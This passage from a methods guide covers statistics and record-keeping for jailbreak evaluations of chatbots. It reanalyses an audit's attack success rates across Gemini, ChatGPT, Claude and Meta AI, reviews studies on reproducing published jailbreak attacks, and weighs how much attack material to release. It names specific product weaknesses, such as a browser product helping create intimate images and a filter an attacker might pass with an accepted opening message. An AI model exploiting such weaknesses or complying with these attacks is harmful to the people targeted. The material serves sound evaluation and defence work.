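But these two categories moved the most out of six, so they would have stood out even if the changes were due to chance. If nothing had changed, six independent tests at the 5% level would have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/6, or 0.0083, and neither p-value is below that.

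Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next smallest with 0.05/5 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Here it stops at the first comparison, because the smallest p-value, 0.015, is above 0.05/6 (about 0.0083). The audit therefore doesn't establish that either category changed.

The memo's claim is about the pattern across categories, so a single test of whether they all changed by the same amount suits it better. For each category, the tester divides the change by the standard error expected from chance and squares the result, then adds up the squares. Self-harm adds 5.9 to the total and cyberbullying adds 7.9. Intimate images can't add anything because every run succeeded on both versions. Even if the other three categories added nothing, the p-value would be about 0.01, assuming the runs are independent. This is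 fairly good evidence that the categories changed by different amounts, but it isn't enough to say which ones changed.

Even that conclusion has two limits. First, all six cyberbullying runs on each version used one objective in two languages, so they show little about other cyberbullying requests. Second, Steel and colleagues tested the older version first, so the two sets of runs differ in date as well as in model. They describe the runs as "differing only in the model served", but they reached both versions through the broker OpenRouter and can't rule out a change at OpenRouter between the two sets.

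A similar problem affects one of the audit's findings about language. Attacks on the newer Gemini version succeeded in 23 of 30 English runs and 14 of 30 French runs. Steel and colleagues consider this gap too large to be noise. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.03, but they compared the languages on seven systems, and 0.03 is above the corrected threshold of about 0.007 for seven tests. On the older version, French had one more success than English. These runs don't establish a language gap, but it is worth testing again with more objectives.

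The tester should decide, before she sees the results, which comparisons to group when correcting for multiple comparisons. If she names one comparison as her main question, it doesn't need a correction. If she looks through six categories for whatever changed, the correction should cover all six, including any she leaves out of the report.

### Showing that a model has not changed

Steel and colleagues say that the newer Gemini version is "neither safer nor less safe" overall. The success rate rose from 58% to 62%, which is far from statistically significant, but even a large change would not be significant in a small enough sample. Again treating the runs as independent, the 90% interval for the change runs from a fall of 11 percentage points to a rise of 18, so the audit is compatible with the newer version being much more vulnerable.

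An equivalence test checks whether the difference is smaller than a margin the tester fixed in advance. The usual procedure, known as TOST, uses two one-sided tests. One checks whether the data rule out a rise as large as the margin, and the other does the same for a fall. If both succeed at the 5% level, the tester can claim equivalence within that margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. Gemini's interval would fit inside a margin of 20 points, but not one of 15.

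A model can pass an equivalence test and still show a significant difference. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, set an equivalence margin of 10 points between the languages, and all 12 models in its equivalence analysis passed. Paired tests still showed significant differences for four of them, of at most 4.8 points. Those differences were probably real, but smaller than the margin.

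The margin can also be a ratio. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026), which studied how attackers get their own web pages into a model's answers, tested whether several factors changed the odds of success by less than 1.5-fold or twofold. All of them met the twofold limit, and the paper concludes that it can rule out large effects but not necessarily smaller ones. Converting such margins into success rates helps readers judge them, because doubling the odds raises a 50% rate to 67% but a 2% rate only to about 4%.

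Few people who claim that two models are equivalent set a margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 16 claims that a compressed model (one stored less precisely to save memory) performed as well as the original. None stated a numerical margin in advance. He also compared 1,707 pairs of published results. The two models had exactly the same score in 145 pairs, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A total can stay the same even when many individual results change in both directions, as may have happened with Gemini.

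He gives a formula for planning such a test when each prompt runs once on each model. It depends on d, the share of prompts on which the two models have different outcomes:

n = 8.56 × d / margin²

This n gives an 80% chance of passing if the true difference is zero. Singh uses 6.18 instead of 8.56, which lowers the chance to 60% because both one-sided tests have to succeed. His tables therefore understate the number of items needed by more than a quarter.

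Gemini's split verdicts imply that two runs of the same objective on the same version differ about a third of the time. At that rate, showing equivalence within 10 points on the audit's list would take about 285 runs of each version instead of 60, and within 5 points about 1,140. This is often affordable for tests run through the API. The 60 runs on the newer Gemini version cost about $1 in fees for the target model, though judging the replies and running the attacker cost extra.

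The same reasoning applies to the claim that Gemini's browser product adds "essentially no protection" compared with its API. Attacks succeeded 5 points more often in the browser, with a 90% interval from 9 points lower to 19 points higher. On these assumptions, the audit rules out a large protective effect but not a modest one. It also can't separate the effect of the browser's safeguards from that of the second, lighter model that handled 40% of the browser runs.

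### The gap between providers

The audit's strongest result is the difference between Claude and the other two systems it tested through the API. ChatGPT and Gemini each complied in 37 of 60 runs and Claude in one, a gap of 60 percentage points. Even if repeats and translations added no information, leaving ten independent observations per system, the 95% interval for the gap would be roughly 29 to 91 points.

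Judge errors could not plausibly explain a gap this large. If Claude had really complied as often as Gemini, the judge would have had to miss 36 of 37 successful attacks on Claude. After having people review the judged conversations, Steel and colleagues report that errors were rare, but they don't give error rates for each product.

Discarded runs are a more serious concern. Only about 58% of attempted attacks produced a valid run, and the team discarded the rest because the attacker model wrote in the wrong language or revealed that it was running a test. Failed attacks tend to last longer, which gives the attacker more chances to make such a mistake. Suppose the attacker makes one on 4% of turns, successful attacks take two turns and failed ones take 20. A true success rate of 44% would then appear as 62%. Discarding runs could therefore exaggerate the rates for ChatGPT and Gemini, but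 a gap of more than 40 points would remain.

The team used a single multi-turn attack method and tested only one Claude model, Haiku 4.5, so the conclusion can't be extended to other kinds of attack or to untested models, including other Claude models.

In their policy memo, Steel and colleagues describe the difference between the most and least resistant products as "a fortyfold gap". The 40 comes from dividing Gemini's 40 successes in the browser by Claude's single success through the API, so it compares different routes. In the browser, Gemini's rate was ten times Claude's and 13 times Meta AI's. Through the API, it was 37 times Claude's. The 95% Wilson interval for Claude's API rate is 0.3% to 8.9%, and dividing Gemini's 67% by those limits gives ratios from seven to more than 200. Because a ratio based on one success is very unstable, the gap in percentage points is a better summary.

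The memo also says that Claude "refused every version" of a request that Gemini answered. This fits the audit's self-harm results, but Claude's browser product helped with creating intimate images in four of six runs. Those were the only successful attacks on the product, so its average attack success rate of 7% doesn't show this specific weakness, which a user could probably exploit again.

Meta AI's 5% success rate needs the most careful reading because its filter blocked the conversation in 87% of runs, mostly at the harmless opening message, before the attacker had asked for anything dangerous. The rate is correct for this attacker, but it doesn't show that the product can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Steel and colleagues note that they did not measure how often it blocks ordinary users. Under the audit's rules, a run ended as soon as it succeeded or the product blocked it,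 so the three successes all came from the roughly eight runs that the filter did not stop. Eight runs are too few for a reliable rate, but an attacker who starts with a message the filter accepts might do much better than 5%.

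## Recording a result so that another team can repeat it

When Google updated Gemini during the McGill audit, the team could repeat its attacks because it still had its own code and settings. An outside team has only what the first team published. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well attacks can be reproduced from published material. They had AI agents rebuild 30 published jailbreak attacks, 22 with access to the original code and eight from the paper's text alone. They then ran each rebuilt attack on one of the models its paper had tested, using the paper's settings and, where practical, its judge.

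### Thirty rebuilt attacks

On average, the rebuilt attacks' success rates were only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, because high and low results cancelled out. Individual rates ranged from 16 points below the published figure to 20 points above it, and the average gap, ignoring direction, was about 6 points. Eighteen rates were within 5 points of the published figure, and six differed from it by more than 10.

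Many of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. If an attack has a true success rate of 85% and two teams each test it on 50 prompts of their own, their measured success rates will differ by nearly 6 percentage points on average.

The average gap is close to zero partly because the agents revised rebuilt attacks that scored too low but not those that scored too high. They revised an attack when it fell more than 10 points short, and the team kept the revision if it scored at least as high as the earlier version. The revisions cut the average shortfall of six attacks from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without them, the average gap across all 30 attacks would have been about −1.5 points.

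The eight attacks rebuilt from text alone scored an average of 4.5 points lower than published, and the 22 rebuilt with the original code scored 2 points higher. Since these were different attacks, Fang and colleagues also rebuilt five attacks both ways. These five had an average success rate of 77.0% in the original papers, 66.5% when rebuilt from text alone, and 86.3% when rebuilt with the code. The code made a difference of about 5 points for the simplest attacks and more than 40 for the most elaborate one. The average difference of 20 points is probably larger than usual, because the team picked some of the five for having exceeded their published rates the most.

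Fang and colleagues trace most of the shortfalls to details that papers leave out, such as default settings, message formats and rules for retrying. For the attack that fell 16 points short, the agents found that the main logic already matched the original code. The remaining gap probably came from details such as the limit on reply length.

One reproduced attack succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 68% in the paper, but it retried failed attempts more times than the original did. The extra retries made it a stronger attack, so the higher rate doesn't show that the paper's figure was too low.

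A rebuilt attack's success rate also depends on who or what rebuilds it. When Fang and colleagues replaced the AI model that planned the work, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. A team that had built only the weaker version might have accused the original paper of exaggerating, so a failed rebuild is weak evidence against a published result. A matching success rate also doesn't prove that two attacks are the same, especially near 100%, where a weaker version may score just as well. Fang and colleagues therefore compared four rebuilt attacks with the original code by hand. All four passed, although three had small discrepancies.

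### When releasing the prompts changes the result

If the first team releases its prompts, another team can replay them without rebuilding the attack. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) provides a public archive for this purpose. It stores each prompt with the model's response, the judge's verdict, the attack's settings and the number of queries the attack used.

For models with public weights, the archive worked well. Success rates on the team's own computers differed from those on a hosting service by at most 1 to 3 percentage points.

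OpenAI's models were less stable. After the release, one attack's success rate on GPT models fell to about 5%, probably because of safety patches, according to Chao and colleagues. In their main results, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 4% on GPT-4, so the fall must have been on GPT-3.5. A second team that replayed the prompts after the fall would have failed to reproduce a result that may have been correct when it was first measured. Chao and colleagues had tested a dated snapshot, so recording its name would not have explained the difference.

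The release may not have caused the fall. Chao and colleagues had also shared the prompts with leading AI companies before publication, and that alone could have led to a fix. Their figures also don't show whether OpenAI blocked those particular prompts or made the model more resistant in general.

A tester can release a random half of her prompts and keep the rest private to help explain any later drop in their success rate. Suppose both halves succeed 47% of the time before the release. If the released half later falls to 5% and the private half stays near 47%, the developer has probably blocked the released wordings. If both halves fall to 5%, the model or its filters have changed more broadly. The provider receives every prompt she tests, so the private half isn't completely secret and she should use it sparingly.

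### Where the noise enters

Two careful teams can get different results even with the right prompts. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) looks for sources of noise in three stages of a safety test: choosing the prompts, running the attack and judging the responses.

Many prompt sets are small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar prompts runs from 42% to 58%. Some teams use only 40 or 50 prompts from a larger list, often without explaining how they chose them. This saves them money, but anyone who later wants a fair comparison has to rerun the older methods on a new selection.

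To measure the noise from running the attack, Beyer and colleagues tried one attack on Llama 3.1 8B with six setups that a careful researcher might use. They counted a request as a success if any of the attack's attempts worked. Five setups included a system prompt but differed in the template that formats the conversation, the characters the attack could use and the precision of the model's weights. Their success rates ranged from 71% to 85%. The sixth had no system prompt, and its success rate was 47%.

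Two widely used judges scored more than five million responses. The resulting success rates differed by up to 25% for some attacks and up to 24% for some models.

Beyer and colleagues recommend using larger prompt sets in full and giving each attack the same budget when comparing them. They ask researchers to document templates, tokenization and weight precision, to use more than one judge, and to check a sample of responses by hand (about 100 would be enough). They also recommend sampling several responses at realistic settings and reporting how often a defended model refuses harmless requests.

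The paper also presents several arguments against its own position. Small prompt sets let researchers with little money test ideas quickly, and 50 prompts are enough to reveal a large effect. On one well-known test of general knowledge, 100 carefully chosen questions gave nearly the same results as the full set of more than 15,000. Language may be too ambiguous for any judge to be fully reliable. Other fields, such as image generation, have advanced quickly despite flawed metrics.

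These are good reasons to run small, imperfect studies, but they don't justify leaving out the details, since a team that can run only 50 prompts can still record which ones it used.

### What to record

The harness should save the following for every trial, including the failures.

| Item | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact request, including the system prompt and earlier messages | Small differences in wording or format can change the success rate |
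| Start and end time, in UTC | The team can match results to outages and updates that the provider announces later |
| Model name requested and model name returned | An alias can point to a new version without notice |
| Account plan and region | A free account may get a smaller model, as in the McGill audit |
| Versions of the library and harness | Default settings and retry rules can change between versions |
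| All settings, including any left at their defaults | The provider can change a default later |
| Every raw response, including refusals and error messages | A new judge can score the same responses, and a time-out won't pass for a refusal |
| Judge's version, instructions and settings | The judge can determine the result |
| Excluded trials, with reasons | Exclusions moved Erdem's success rate from 61% to 100% |
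| Planned number of trials and stopping rule | Stopping at the first success inflates the rate |

Details about the judge matter as much as details about the model. Nguyen and colleagues found that one class of attack had an average success rate of 96.0% when they judged success by searching for key phrases, and 2.7% when a language model applied a stricter standard. Chao and colleagues chose an open-weight judge for their archive partly because a commercial one could change. Another team can download the same judge's weights and check the verdicts years later.

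Here is a record for one invented prompt that a tester sent through an API and in a browser:

| Field | API | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Prompt 17, trial 4 | Prompt 17, trial 4 |
| Request | One user message, no system prompt; full request saved | Same text in a new chat; system prompt not shown |
| Start (UTC) | 12 September, 14:03:22 | 12 September, 14:09:40 |
| End (UTC) | 14:03:31 | 14:10:05 |
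| Model requested | examplemodel-latest | "Example Model" in the menu |
| Model returned | examplemodel-2026-08-14 | Not shown |
| Account and region | Paid developer account, Canada | Free plan, Canada |
| Software | Library 2.4.1, harness version 31 | Firefox 140 ESR, page in English |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, limit of 4,000 tokens, no tools | Memory off, web search automatic, temperature not shown |
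| Excluded attempts | None | One time-out at 11:20, rerun at 14:09 under the retry rule |
| Raw response | Saved, 212 words | Saved, 540 words, with screen recording |
| Judge | Snapshot of 2 June, instructions version 3, temperature 0 | Same |
| Verdict | Refusal | Success |
| Stopping rule | Ten valid trials per prompt | Ten valid trials per prompt |

A colleague who reads this record can see that the API and browser results may not be comparable. The tester used a paid account for the API and a free plan in the browser, which may have given her a smaller model. The record can't show whether it did, but the colleague will know to repeat the browser trials on a paid plan.

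The tester wrote "not shown" where the browser hid something, because a blank field could also mean that she forgot to check. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a public collection that documents how people evaluate AI models, similarly treats every missing field as a claim that the evaluator did not make.

### Official guidance

Official guidance on reporting is new, and much of it does not cover red teaming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until the end of March 2026 on a draft guide to ordinary benchmarks. In that notice, NIST says consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluation are "only beginning to emerge".

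In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who adjust their procedure as they go to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. The document mostly covers tests of what models can do and explicitly excludes red-team testing, but this recommendation applies equally well to red teaming. Without a record of the changes, readers can't tell whether a tester planned her setup or tried ten and kept the one with the highest success rate.

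*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) on its website, asks evaluators to publish the model version, temperature, system prompts, and the judge's version and instructions. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all results and asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. For jailbreak tests, however, it advises against publishing anything that could help someone misuse a model, which may include the exact request at the top of the tester's record.

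### How much to release

A team can release everything, release the sensitive parts only to people it has vetted, or publish hashes and counts. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can recover the text from the hash.

| Release | What a second team can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, responses and code, to everyone | Whether the prompts still work, whether the judge was right, and whether the attack works on other models | Whether a later failure is due to an error in the original or a fix made since |
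| The same material, to vetted teams | The same things, if the team gets access | Other readers have to trust the vetted team |
| Hashes and counts only | The arithmetic, and whether a file shown later matches the published hash | Whether the prompts were suitable, the verdicts correct and the trials genuine |

Chao and colleagues make three arguments for full release: the code for most attacks is already public, search engines can find most of the information that their prompts request, and developers can use the prompts to train safer models. The argument about search engines is weakest for weapons, where specialist knowledge may be the main thing an attacker lacks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* gave that category particular scrutiny for this reason. It also warns that developers can train a model on public prompts, which raises its score without making it more resistant to other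 attacks. If a prompt works on an open-weight model, no company can patch the copies that people have already downloaded.

MLCommons withholds its attack prompts and code but publishes its scoring rules, the judge's error rates and average results. Under attack, the share of unsafe responses rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%, but an outsider can't check either rate. MLCommons reserves the full evidence for authorised reviewers, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attack code. A review by a team with no ties to MLCommons would be more convincing.

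MLCommons also withholds each model's results for individual types of harm, because it can't yet calculate margins of error that include the judge's mistakes. This is a good rule for sensitive results, since a misleading figure can damage a company's reputation or lead attackers to look for a weakness that may not exist.

ISED recommends deciding separately what to share with the public, with trusted bodies such as government institutes, and with the model's developer. This seems the best approach for most dangerous prompts, because the developer needs the details to fix the fault and an independent team needs them to confirm it. Vetting should start early, because the provider may withdraw the model before the second team can replay the prompts.

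Hashes are most useful as a first step towards a vetted review. If the tester publishes a hash of every prompt and response along with her results, she can't replace a weak example later without being detected. Short prompts and prompts from public lists need extra protection, because anyone can hash likely candidates until one matches. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random string to each file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until the review.

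The reviewer can then pick files at random and ask to see them. Suppose the tester claims 200 successes, but 20 of them are refusals that the judge misread. A reviewer who reads 20 of the 200 has an 89% chance of finding at least one mistake. Sharing a sample requires much less disclosure than sharing the full set, but the reviewer has to run the prompts to find out whether they still work.

Even if the tester can't release any prompts, she can identify each one by a code and publish its number of successes and trials. Readers can then calculate the one-shot, any-of-k and all-of-k rates and check her confidence intervals.
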